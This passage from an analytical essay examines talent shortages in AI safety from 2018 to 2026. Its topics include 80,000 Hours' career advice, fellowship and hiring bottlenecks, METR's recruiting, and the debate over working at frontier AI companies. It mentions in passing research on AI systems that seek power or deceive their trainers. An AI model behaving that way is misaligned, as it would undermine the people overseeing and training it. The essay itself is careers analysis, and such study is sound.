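A second group of eight included operations management, founding organisations, journalism, American electoral politics and earning to give. In 2018, the equivalent page featured AI safety research, AI policy and operations.

Most of these careers don't require training in machine learning. Fieldbuilders, grantmakers and founders create places for other people to work, so their inclusion suggests that 80,000 Hours had accepted much of what Kulveit and Raemon wrote about the lack of mentors and structure. Research and policy proposals achieve little if no government or company acts on them, and the addition of advocacy, journalism and electoral politics implies that 80,000 Hours now also thought political support was scarce.

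But the length of the list is weak evidence of how many jobs were hard to fill, because 80,000 Hours had also widened its view of the problem. Todd said on the podcast that people used to equate AI risk with a technical challenge for researchers, whereas he now expected something like the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. Addressing extreme concentration of power, for instance, requires social scientists and people who understand international politics. 80,000 Hours could add a career to the list because a new part of the problem seemed important, even if no employer had reported trouble hiring for it.

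To identify actual shortages, Todd relied on 80,000 Hours' surveys of organisations it considered valuable. Many said they most needed operations staff, such as managers, accountants and recruiters. He added communications and government policy to the list of shortages, and still thought more technical researchers would be useful. Leaders' demand for operations staff had fallen within a year of the 2018 survey, so it makes sense to check current vacancies before retraining.

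#### Moving into AI safety within months

Todd said people could get into operations, communications and policy jobs in a couple of months without a background in AI. In his method, as summarised on the EA Forum, a newcomer reads a short list of essential articles, takes a BlueDot course and decides which kind of work suits them. They then ask people at the organisations they want to join what would make them the best candidate in three months. Finally, they apply widely, including for fellowships, and produce a piece of work they can show employers. Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, turned this into a three-month guide.

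The contrast with the doctoral route of 2017 is enormous, and short timelines make it more important. If the Google engineer who donates $125,000 a year has only three years left in which to do good, a five-year doctorate is useless. By the earlier formula, three months of preparation are worthwhile if they give the engineer a little over a 1 per cent chance of getting a job worth $1 million a year, the 2018 median for a senior hire. For a job worth $150,000 a year, the median for a junior hire, the chance would have to be about 45 per cent.

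The three-month plan is therefore a good bet for an experienced manager with a realistic chance of a senior post, but a much worse one for an engineer who already donates a lot and would start in a junior role. Todd did not say what proportion of people succeed.

Todd's favourite example of a career change took considerably longer. Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy at Oxford and wanted to continue, but could not see how to have a large impact that way. She went to the Behavioural Insights Team to work on evidence-based policy, moved into AI ethics and policy, and eventually led the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Todd told her story to show that people can become interested in work they had no passion for at first. It also shows that a few years in a neighbouring field can be useful.

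### Advice for people who keep their jobs

Most people can't switch to AI safety. Todd suggested that they instead donate, spread accurate ideas about AI or help build political support for slowing its development. He gave METR as an example of what donors could fund. It had about 30 promising projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter, so completing them all would take roughly four to eight years. By Todd's 2015 definition, this may equally be a talent constraint, because a donation will speed up the work only if METR can use it to hire suitable people.

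In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for 80,000 Hours in November, Wiblin (2026) made the fullest case for helping without changing jobs. He listed seven projects, beginning with speaking candidly to friends and colleagues, posting one's views on social media, and contacting elected representatives. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already thought AI was advancing dangerously fast, but they didn't yet consider it one of the most important issues. Politicians fear blame for a disaster they were warned about, so Wiblin expected them to act if voters cared more.

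Wiblin thought the American government could stop a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without much difficulty if it made this its top priority. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and are kept in large buildings at known locations. China might agree to a treaty if it also came to see the race as too dangerous. Wiblin listed other ways to put pressure on China if it didn't agree, with sabotage as a last resort.

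Nearly everyone can contribute by following this advice, an advantage Todd had seen in donations in 2015. A teacher who writes to a member of parliament does not displace a better-qualified letter writer, and AI specialists are too few to show politicians what ordinary people think. Wiblin also pointed out that people who talk about AI may persuade someone else to work on it full time.

How much one person achieves this way is very uncertain. Wiblin called each person's effect modest and did not compare it with a donation or a year of research, although 80,000 Hours usually tries to make such comparisons. The advice also carries a risk he raised in 2017, that clumsy advocates might encourage an arms race. Companies and governments were already racing by 2026, which weakens that objection, but a campaign that frightened American voters without persuading China could still strengthen the politicians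 who wanted to win the race.

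## 2025–2026: Many applicants, few senior people

Newcomers who followed 80,000 Hours' three-month plan were applying to employers who had plenty of applicants but still couldn't find the staff they wanted. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS training programme, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, who described a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise others. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops, so an organisation may be unable to take on another beginner even when it has the money.

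These organisations therefore looked for people who needed hardly any supervision, which usually meant experienced researchers who could choose their own questions and contribute immediately. They also gave more weight to a recommendation from a respected colleague who had worked with the candidate than to credentials, interviews or publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use because, as one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant.

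The account is credible partly because it is unflattering to MATS, which trains mostly junior researchers and was reporting that employers had trouble absorbing them. But it is a summary of impressions and gives no figures for vacancies or how long they stayed open. A reader who asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 study had held up was told that nobody had formally checked.

Some large organisations had people free to manage new staff but could not hire because of internal headcount limits. AI companies mostly had their existing engineers, who knew the company's systems, build safety measures into products. Outsiders had little chance of learning this work, even if they took many courses.

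### How supervision limits hiring

An employer can be short of staff and still turn away good people, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a senior researcher with nobody to supervise produces four useful results a year. Each junior produces one and a half, but supervising each one reduces the senior researcher's own output by half a result. Three juniors therefore raise the total to seven. With a fourth, the supervisor has too little time for each, every junior's output falls by a third, and the total drops to six.

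| Juniors per supervisor | Supervisor's own results | Juniors' results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

An institute with four senior researchers should therefore employ 12 juniors. If one junior leaves and 300 people apply, of whom 40 could do the job under supervision, the institute hires one and rejects 39 capable applicants. A donor who pays for another junior post would reduce the institute's output by one result a year. Even filling that post with someone twice as productive as the other juniors would add nothing, because their work would only offset the fall in everyone else's output.

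By contrast, another senior researcher would add seven results a year, four of their own and three from supervising three of the rejected applicants. Someone who produced only as much as an ordinary junior but needed no supervision would add one and a half results. The director is right to prefer that person to the more gifted one who needs supervision.

By Todd's 2015 definition, this institute is talent constrained for senior researchers but not for junior ones. Its director, if asked in a survey whether the institute was short of talent, would truthfully say yes, but that answer would be very misleading to a new graduate.

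The shortage can also last for years, because senior researchers have to come from somewhere. If each trains *k* juniors at a time, and a share *f* of them become supervisors after *T* years, the number of supervisors grows each year by

$$(1+kf)^{1/T}-1$$

If each supervisor has three juniors, a third of whom become supervisors after four years, and nobody leaves, the number of supervisors doubles in that time, growing by 19 per cent a year. If applications grow by 50 per cent a year, there will be five times as many after four years but only twice as many places. An employer that used to accept 5 per cent of applicants would then accept 2 per cent, despite having doubled in size.

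Experienced people from other fields could speed this up if they needed less than four years to become useful supervisors. They needn't be outstanding researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the spring 2026 review of hiring in the field, described research managers as particularly hard to find and pointed out that a good one doesn't have to be a great researcher. Suppose the institute hires a manager who takes over enough planning and day-to-day guidance that each senior researcher can supervise four juniors without any loss of quality. The institute can then employ four more juniors, each of whom adds one result a year after allowing for the supervisor's time, so the manager adds four results a year without doing any research.

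### Two thousand fellows a year

Fellowships had become the usual way for researchers to enter AI safety, and the review projected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. The reviewer's research, then unpublished, found that many fellowships accepted fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Many also accepted fewer people than they had room for.

In 2025, McAleese counted about 1,100 people in the field, too few for it to have employed all these graduates. If all fellowships matched the 80 per cent placement rate that MATS reports, they would send 1,600 to 2,000 people into AI safety in a single year. The fellowship totals count some people more than once because they attend several programmes, and McAleese's count missed some workers. Even so, either the field was growing far faster than before or most programmes placed a much smaller share of their fellows than MATS did. The review could not determine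 which, because it found no reliable estimate of the field's size in 2026.

Fellowships also compete with employers for supervisors' time. At MATS's ratio of three or four scholars per mentor, 2,000 fellows would need 500 to 670 mentors. One mentor can take several groups a year, and some programmes offer much lighter supervision, but the demand is still heavy for a field with 600 technical staff.

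Places may have gone unfilled because too few applicants were good enough, or also because programmes had trouble recognising the good ones. Some programmes received thousands of applications for each cohort and could spend only a little time on each. The review noted that even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with later performance.

Suppose 2,000 people apply for 60 places through such a process, their scores and true ability are normally distributed, and the correlation between the two is 0.5. The programme will then accept only about 12 of the 60 best applicants. The people it accepts will still be well above average, so the programme may look very successful while most of the strongest applicants conclude that they aren't good enough.

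The review suggested some remedies that would take little effort. Programmes could tell applicants when they met the standard but were rejected only for lack of places, send them a list of similar programmes, or let them go straight to another programme's interview stage. These steps would help because programmes look for different things, so an applicant who doesn't suit one may suit another. They would help less in the job market afterwards, where the same graduates would still be competing for the attention of the same senior people.

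Employers disagreed about how fellowships could help them choose whom to hire. Some told MATS that three months was often too short to tell whether someone could work independently or did well only under close supervision. Others wanted trials of just four weeks, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Another suggestion was for each mentor to write a standard report on a fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence, which would be especially useful to fellows whose mentors were not already friends of the employer.

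### Security, policy and leadership

The evidence was uneven outside mainstream technical research. Some of the clearest was for information security. An analysis cited in the review found that nearly half of the AI-company jobs on 80,000 Hours' board required it, yet very few programmes taught it to people entering AI safety. A vacancy is better evidence of what the movement needs than a leader's guess, but it doesn't show how long the job took to fill.

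The review found 15 to 20 policy fellowships, which together produced perhaps several hundred graduates a year. Most had plenty of applicants, but at least a few left places empty. The most comprehensive public account of what policy employers wanted dated from 2023, before governments had passed much of the legislation that policy staff now work on. Newer, unpublished information suggested a need for experienced political operators and for people who understood both the technology and policy. The review's conclusions about policy were its least certain.

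MATS's interviewees, only a few of whom worked in governance, gave a plausible reason for the shortage. They said many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed, how Congress differed from the executive branch or how officials actually made policy. People learn much of this by working in government. Governance work also requires getting on with people who disagree with you and being willing to accept a partial victory. A machine-learning course teaches none of this, so the large supply of technical fellows does little to fill these jobs.

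The evidence for a shortage of founders in AI safety was weaker still, and the review found none that was solid. Its author guessed that people started a few tens of organisations a year, and didn't know of any incubator that had published figures on a lack of promising applicants. There might be enough potential founders but too little support for them. Founders usually need to build credibility first, commonly through a research career, which tends to exclude people whose talent lies elsewhere.

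A shortage of leaders would be hard to detect from outside. If a director leaves and nobody suitable applies, one of the researchers may take over out of a sense of duty. The organisation then has no vacancy, but it has lost a researcher and gained a manager who may not want to manage. According to the review, this is likely because AI safety gives people little reward for becoming leaders. In most companies, the chief executive has more pay and status than anyone else, whereas in AI safety a technical researcher may have as much of both as a director, with less risk.

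The same few organisations supplied much of the evidence on all these roles. The review relied mainly on MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd, and its section on grantmakers relied on staff at Coefficient Giving, which also funds MATS. These organisations see more candidates than almost anyone else, and the funding link doesn't make their reports false. But a programme that trains people and a foundation that pays for the training are likely to notice problems that training can solve. Employers have less reason to publicise their own low pay or bad interview processes.

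### The shortage of people who don't do research

By one count from spring 2026, there were about seven non-research fellowships, with around 300 fellows a year in total, and more than 20 research fellowships, with at least 2,000. The non-research fellowships had to supply programme managers, recruiters, communications staff, chiefs of staff and fieldbuilders.

This imbalance alone does not prove a shortage. The people who made the count were launching their own residency for generalists. They also estimated that a few hundred people did generalist work, compared with a few thousand researchers. By those rough estimates, the fellowships were training people in roughly the same proportions as the field employed them.

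Their evidence from hiring was stronger. Research vacancies often attracted dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies attracted hundreds of applications, but often five or fewer came from people who were competent, cared about the mission and understood AI safety well enough. As in 2018, organisations could usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but someone who runs a research programme has to decide whom to admit and which projects deserve help.

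Senior operations staff seemed especially scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* drew on five interviews with people who did this work, and described a choice between juniors who shared the organisation's aims and experienced managers who didn't. A good head of operations may let an organisation hire several more researchers, so an empty post can delay other hiring. In the invented institute, this person would be worth more than any of the 300 applicants for the research job.

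Generalists found it hard to get started because training programmes selected for research ability. Research fellowships gave newcomers experience, contacts and a mentor who could recommend them, but generalists who could not get in had to rely on personal connections. University groups might have supplied staff, since their organisers learned to run events and recruit people. But most organisers were studying computer science or something similar and wanted to become researchers, partly because technical jobs usually paid better.

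The review went too far in claiming that almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders existed outside AI safety and effective altruism. A commenter replied that environmental, labour, religious and public-health movements had employed such people for decades. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation founded in the nineteenth century, has chapters in every state. If such people are hard to find, that is a problem for recruiters to solve.

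Experienced outsiders who did apply often had a hard time. Interviews in 2026 covered 18 professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people on the hiring side. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post. Some employers said they would rather leave a job empty than risk a bad hire, even though many of them thought AI would become extremely dangerous within a few years.

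The hiring managers disagreed about whether good applicants were rare. One said that each round produced at least 20 people who looked qualified to advance immediately. Another found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Both reports can be true if many applicants look qualified but few are. They also suggest that employers had not learned which signs to look for. A former technology manager who has led 50 people, for example, may know how to do the job but not know the vocabulary that an interviewer associates with commitment.

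### METR's shortage at $500,000 a year

The most convincing evidence of a real shortage in 2026 came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Business Insider visited its Berkeley office that July. According to a Chinese account of the resulting article, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), METR had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but could not find the people. METR researcher Neev Parikh said the lack of staff limited how many questions it could study, particularly about the internal reasoning of AI models.

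METR (2026) advertised a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116 for its main research and engineering job and was willing to pay very experienced and exceptional researchers much more. By September it was also advertising for a head of information security, with a salary range of $402,048 to $578,583.

This is close to the evidence needed to answer Naik's 2014 objection: an employer that offers high pay and still can't hire enough people. Another $400,000 from a foundation would not by itself have given METR a suitable researcher, so METR was talent constrained by Todd's definition. The lack of staff also explains the backlog of projects that Todd mentioned on the 80,000 Hours podcast that spring.

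Barnes also had little reason to exaggerate, because saying that money isn't the problem may discourage donors, and METR was still asking for donations. But she didn't say how many vacancies, applicants or rejected offers METR had, so it's unclear how many more people it would hire at these salaries if they applied.

METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the leading AI companies, but the companies also give their staff shares, which may be worth far more than the salary. A researcher who leaves one of them for METR may take a very large pay cut. Chris Painter, METR's president, thought more company employees might join if governments set clear rules for testing AI, since the work would then have a more certain role, and he expected that the field could then grow very quickly. If he was right, the supply of people depended partly on law and politics, which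 neither salaries nor career advice could quickly change.

In the first half of 2026, METR was mainly hiring people to run and improve its tests, and it put more emphasis on software engineering and getting research done than on originality. A separate advertisement for a cloud engineer required at least eight years' experience, which few students in AI safety fellowships would have had, and listed familiarity with AI safety only as an advantage. So at least one employer with an acute shortage was looking for skills that were common in the technology industry.

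For someone like the Google engineer who earns $250,000 and gives away half, a job at METR removes the old conflict between direct work and earning to give. Even at the bottom of the advertised range, the engineer could keep donating $125,000 and have more left to live on than before. (The $250,000 is a 2012 figure, and a senior engineer at a large technology company may now earn much more.) The choice then depends on whether METR would make an offer, which the engineer can find out by applying. METR pays candidates for its work tests and usually asks them to come for a trial of about two days, compared with the three months Open Philanthropy needed in 2018.

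METR did find some of the people it wanted. In September, Benton (2026) announced in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he would join it, because he thought AI companies were imposing unprecedented risks on society and that competition made all of them spend too little on safety. By November, METR also listed Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known safety researcher, among its technical staff.

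These hires show that METR could attract senior people, but they add less to AI safety as a whole than they do to METR. Benton already worked on safety at Anthropic, so the field gains only the difference between what he can do in the two jobs. In an online exchange about METR's effect on other groups, someone involved in its hiring estimated that only two or three of its employees had come from full-time technical safety jobs. Another participant disagreed, and recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years. Both could be right, since some of those people may have been studying, looking for projects or doing other kinds of work.

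### The dispute of February 2026

Applicants had been complaining since 2019 that the demand for talent did not extend to them. In February 2026 a member of the EA Forum raised the same complaint, asking employers why they didn't create more jobs if they had money and the problems were urgent. The member said that every new job on the 80,000 Hours job board seemed to attract hundreds of people with excellent credentials.

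The manager of the job board gave two main reasons. Many applicants had great credentials but lacked the skills and knowledge of the field that a job required. Organisations also had limited capacity to manage more people, so existing employers could not always take on more staff even when a problem needed more work. He added that there were many valuable jobs outside effective altruist organisations, and that competition for them was less severe.

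Both reasons match what employers told MATS. But the questioner replied that the first applied to any employer with a strong pool of applicants. An employer with 300 good candidates will choose someone who can start immediately and ignore those who would be excellent after two months' training. When technology companies urgently needed people during the pandemic, they had instead hired quickly, accepted imperfect candidates and trained them.

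That comparison is less favourable than it sounds, because many technology companies later laid off large numbers of the people they had hired. They also began with thousands of managers, whereas a nonprofit with 20 staff that doubled in a year would have hardly anyone to teach the newcomers. A bad safety evaluation could also give the public false confidence in a dangerous model.

The questioner's answer to the second reason was better. If management limits growth, funders should pay for middle managers, induction and training, and advisers should say that the field needs managers. In the invented institute, one research manager makes room for four more juniors. If an organisation has money, believes it has only a few years and still doesn't try to hire such a manager, it either doubts that one exists or isn't treating growth as urgent. Leaders in the 2019 survey had already named a lack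 of managers as one of their main constraints, so funders had had seven years to respond. They had paid for some of this work, such as the research managers at MATS, but had put far more effort into training researchers.

Other commenters were more concerned about honesty than about organisational growth. One compared the movement to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The advertisement is true, since the tacos are good, but people who crossed town for nothing will not come back. The commenter thought 80,000 Hours should keep advertising and give people an accurate idea of their chances.

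This is a fair criticism of a general appeal for people, but 80,000 Hours would have trouble fully addressing it. It could easily tell readers that a typical fellowship accepts 3 per cent of applicants. Estimating the chances of a 40-year-old operations manager from a bank would be much harder, because employers had published so little about which experienced outsiders they hired. Even average numbers of applicants, interviews and offers for each type of job would have helped that manager more than another survey of what leaders needed.

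### Location, citizenship and background

Some of the people employers overlooked could not have met the jobs' requirements. American policy work usually requires living in or near Washington, and European policy work often requires living in Brussels. Government posts may require citizenship, a security clearance, or a degree in law or public policy. A nonprofit can't waive a clearance requirement to hire a better candidate from abroad, so these jobs can be hard to fill even when there are many good applicants worldwide.

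Employers have more choice about other restrictions. METR expects technical staff to work from its Berkeley office three to five days a week. It can probably sponsor their visas, and as a nonprofit it is exempt from the lottery for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. But in its general advertisement, METR required operations staff to work in person and offered visa help only to exceptional candidates. An experienced operations manager in Nairobi could therefore have almost no chance of a job there, despite having the skills that people in the field most often said it lacked.

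A commenter on *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that "talent" usually meant people in the United States or Europe, particularly Britain, where most jobs and fellowships were. The few opportunities open to applicants from anywhere were mainly for technical people. In-person trials are a similar obstacle, because they may require a visa and time off work even if the employer pays for the flight.

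Family responsibilities and lack of money exclude others. Much of the preparation that makes a candidate credible is unpaid or badly paid, and several of the experienced professionals interviewed in 2026 had spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications and volunteer projects. A person with savings and no children can do this for a year. One participant in the February dispute had small children, a demanding job and no degree from a famous university, and wondered whether there was any point in applying. They said they could accept that the movement didn't need them, but would like to be told.

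Employers rely heavily on trusted references, which makes all of this worse. An employer in Berkeley knows how to interpret praise from a MATS mentor but not from a public-health department in Ohio. Several people in AI safety told one person with more than 20 years in public health that former government employees were too rigid for the field, although public-health workers regularly make emergency decisions with very little information. References from insiders may predict performance better, but only candidates who have already worked with an insider can get them, and for most newcomers that means first getting one of the fellowships that reject 97 per cent of applicants.

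## 2018–2026: The dispute over sending people to AI companies

Many of the jobs that newcomers to AI safety most want are at the companies building the most capable AI. Safety research came to be done there partly because universities could not compete. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, in the early 2010s people who hoped to build AI for humanity's benefit joined organisations such as DeepMind, which offered more resources, research time and prestige than a university. Technology companies now develop most of the important parts of leading models. Advice to work on AI safety therefore sends some people to these companies, which gain safety research, skilled staff and a reputation for caution.

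In 2018, 80,000 Hours counted it as a success when people went to work at AI companies, as Daniel Ziegler did at OpenAI. By October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, was asking safety-minded staff to leave these companies.

### How 80,000 Hours became more cautious

The 80,000 Hours job board used to list company jobs with little visible connection to safety. One critic wrote to its staff after finding an IT support engineer at OpenAI and a product manager and a prompt engineer at Anthropic listed under AI safety. 80,000 Hours removed a software engineering job that the critic had questioned but kept listing similar ones. In February 2024 Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours wrote that the main reason for listing such jobs was career capital, because a job at a leading company could be the best step for some readers even if it had nothing to do with safety.

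80,000 Hours asked people it regarded as experts whether someone worried about AI should be open to work that makes AI more capable. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) draws on that survey and two later ones, and quotes an anonymous respondent who thought one more person would hardly speed up AI. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so a newcomer would enlarge that group by 1/6,000. The same person might later lead a new area of safety research. By headcount, joining a safety field of 300 people has 20 times the proportional effect.

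But the typical conference author was not building the largest models. If 500 people were doing most of that work (an invented figure), a newcomer would add one part in 500, and most of the respondent's advantage would disappear. 80,000 Hours had another concern about the argument, that people could use it to justify unethical work. Still, it did not rule out taking a somewhat harmful job as a step towards a better one.

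In the first version of the review, from June 2023, 80,000 Hours said that many roles had a high potential to reduce risk. It also listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance among the advantages. It began revising the review in May 2024 because events over the preceding year had made it more concerned about these jobs (Koehler, 2024).

Most of those events took place at OpenAI. In autumn 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and most of the directors who had opposed him lost their seats. In spring 2024 senior members of the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, resigned. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power but reportedly didn't provide it. It then dissolved the team. The public also learned that OpenAI had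 used financial pressure to make departing staff promise not to criticise it or reveal that they had made the promise.

The revised review says "some" roles could do a lot of good, and its recommendation is "it's complicated". It also says that hoping to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there. This is a considerable retreat, because influence from inside had been one of the attractions of working there.

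### The OpenAI vacancies

In July 2024, Raemon argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI had lost its claim to free help with recruitment. Raemon accepted that some individuals might do good there, but a public job board can't select for the qualities they would need: a good understanding of the company, independent judgement, and the ability to distinguish research that prevents catastrophes from research that merely makes the next product work better.

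Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, agreed that OpenAI had behaved manipulatively and said he no longer trusted it to put existential safety first. He had already cut the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. He thought security staff did good even at a reckless company, because the world is better off if nobody steals its models. He also thought safety researchers could do important work there even if they had little power.

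Raemon doubted that Barnes could tell which jobs were really about safety. One OpenAI advertisement for an alignment researcher listed writing machine-learning code, running experiments and designing new ways of using language models in alignment research. Raemon thought there was a 60 per cent chance that this was essentially a job improving capabilities. Barnes relied on the description of the team as working to keep AI systems obedient once people could no longer supervise them directly. He said he would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI made its stated goal less about safety.

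These tests were useful, but they would expose a misleading description only after people had taken the jobs. Raemon also pointed out that OpenAI had just broken a specific promise to a safety team, which made its descriptions of other safety teams a poor basis for advice. Barnes had the better argument on security jobs, because the benefit of protecting a model from theft doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI's account of its intentions.

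Another commenter doubted that the listings achieved much, even if the jobs were good. The commenter argued that OpenAI was the most famous AI company in the world, so someone who had to learn about it from 80,000 Hours was unlikely to make an important contribution. The listing would mainly persuade people who were unsure, by implying that 80,000 Hours approved. This argument applies replaceability to the advertisement as well as the worker, since good candidates might have applied without it. It is strong for famous research posts but weaker for security posts, because an experienced engineer may know of OpenAI without having considered working there. Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round also suggests that some excellent candidates apply only when somebody encourages them.

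Much of the remaining argument was about whether listing a job endorsed the employer. Barnes said it didn't. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that many readers would naturally think it did, and suggested separate sections for employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to support and for useful jobs at other organisations. Oliver Habryka compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which must be willing to publish bad ratings. He drafted a warning that likened safety work at OpenAI to joining a tobacco company to reduce the harm it does.

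Barnes changed the disclaimer within two days but kept the jobs. A year later he said the board's policy was not to post capabilities jobs at the leading companies. He would not post a job he thought harmful, even in the hope that a reader would do less harm in it than someone else. Critics still objected that viewers of a popular new 80,000 Hours video could reach vacancies at AI companies more easily than they could reach the article explaining the risks.

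The board's influence on this choice may have grown since. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change on the board, because it had come to see AI as an emergency that needed everyone who could help (*Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026). Experienced people who use the board now see fewer alternatives to AI, though it links to other boards that list such jobs.

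### Safety jobs and other company jobs

The current review recommends considering technical safety research, some governance work, designing policies for releasing models safely, and information security. It tells readers to avoid most other company jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to want the whole business to succeed. These jobs include sales, marketing, fundraising, general operations, and recruitment, which can bring in the engineers who build the next model.

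This distinction is useful, but a job title doesn't show which side the work falls on. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. 80,000 Hours notes that it has helped people control models but has arguably also accelerated AI by making models more useful. A safety researcher may therefore reduce the risk from a model while also helping the company fund its next one.

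The review also distinguishes between kinds of capabilities work. In 2024 it described building larger models with more data and computing power as the work that accelerated AI most, and work after a model's initial training as usually contributing less. Companies have since made much of their progress through further training, so an engineer can no longer assume that such work has little effect on the pace of AI development.

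Access is the best reason to do safety work inside a company. Staff can study stronger models, use more computing power, and work with the people who decide how to train and release them. An outsider can propose a better safety procedure, but an employee may be able to test it on an unreleased model. According to the review, the experience is also valuable to people who later work elsewhere.

A responsible company might also set an example or warn the world about danger in its own systems, and it may need to be at the forefront to do so. This argument supports working at a company only if that company is more careful than its rivals. Every leading company faces the same commercial pressure, and 80,000 Hours advises readers to look for actions that require a sacrifice rather than trust what managers say.

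People who join may change their minds for bad reasons. Their colleagues chose to work at the company and mostly believe in it, and shares received over several years make leaving expensive. Suppose the Google engineer from the earlier examples joins an AI company for $600,000 (an invented salary), buys a house and comes to rely on the extra income. The engineer then has a financial reason to find the company's safety plans convincing. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping enough savings to quit, having friends outside the company and staying in touch with other people who worry about AI.

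Well-known safety researchers also lend a company their credibility. An academic who wrote a report with OpenAI researchers came to trust the company more because those researchers sincerely supported outside oversight. The researchers did not know that OpenAI's leaders were writing contracts that would punish former employees for criticizing the company. The academic thought the report had probably made OpenAI look more trustworthy to others too.

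### What replaceability does to the harm and the benefit

If someone else would take the job, both its harm and its benefit shrink, though not necessarily by the same amount. Let *s* be the risk that a worker removes in a year and *a* the risk they add by speeding up AI. Write *s′* and *a′* for the next candidate. Taking the job changes the total by

$$(s-s')-(a-a')$$

An example with invented numbers shows why the next candidate's motives matter. A safety researcher removes 10 units of risk and adds 4. The next candidate codes equally well but cares less about safety, so would remove 7 and add 4. An engineer who builds larger models removes 1 unit by raising concerns and adds 10. The next candidate for that job would remove none and add 9.

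| Job | Effect if the post would stay empty | Effect if the next candidate would take it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 6 units less risk | 3 units less risk |
| Building larger models | 9 units more risk | No change |

On these numbers, replaceability halves the value of the safety job and makes the capabilities job harmless. A company that hires almost anyone with the right skills will build the larger model with or without a particular engineer, so the engineer can learn a great deal there without doing damage. Many people have defended capabilities jobs to 80,000 Hours with some version of this argument.

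80,000 Hours rejects the argument that someone else would do the job anyway. It says a job offer is evidence that the employer expects the candidate to do better work than the next person, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talent, so another good applicant probably increases the total amount of work they do. 80,000 Hours adds that there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing harm oneself, even when someone else would do it.

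The reply is consistent with the rest of its advice. Anyone who says that safety researchers are scarce, and that each one therefore matters, can't simply assume that capabilities researchers are easy to replace. One job could be harder to fill than the other, but showing this would require figures on applicants and unfilled posts for both, which AI companies do not generally publish.

The comparison also depends on what the worker would do elsewhere. If the safety researcher in the example could remove 5 units of risk at a nonprofit whose post would otherwise stay empty, going there does more good than taking the company job from a suitable runner-up. Geoffrey Irving similarly argued in July 2026 that leadership posts in nonprofits and government mattered more than one more senior post at a company. METR's trouble hiring gives this some support. Government institutes can't match what the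 companies pay, so they may have nobody else to hire if a senior researcher turns them down, whereas Anthropic may have another strong candidate.

### People who joined, stayed and left

Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic shows that a company can offer work a nonprofit can't. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that investigated how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. His own research covered AI systems that seek power or deceive the people training them. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced in November that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the written principles behind it. Only Anthropic's staff can write those principles, though outside philosophers can criticise them. Carlsmith plainly didn't join because he thought the technology was safe. His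 move also took a senior researcher away from the largest funder of AI safety.

Jacob Coxon, by contrast, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), he said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff did understand, but were in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He also called on other employees to rethink their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

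Coxon's resignation is better evidence about capabilities jobs than about safety jobs. In posts that Revkin (2026) reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, Coxon wrote that he worked on pretraining, the initial training that gives a model most of its general knowledge. 80,000 Hours would have advised most readers against that work.

Coxon's finances made his warning more credible. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. His announcement had over 115 million views within days. An outsider making the same claims would probably have reached far fewer people, which suggests that some of the value of having worried people inside a company may come when they leave.

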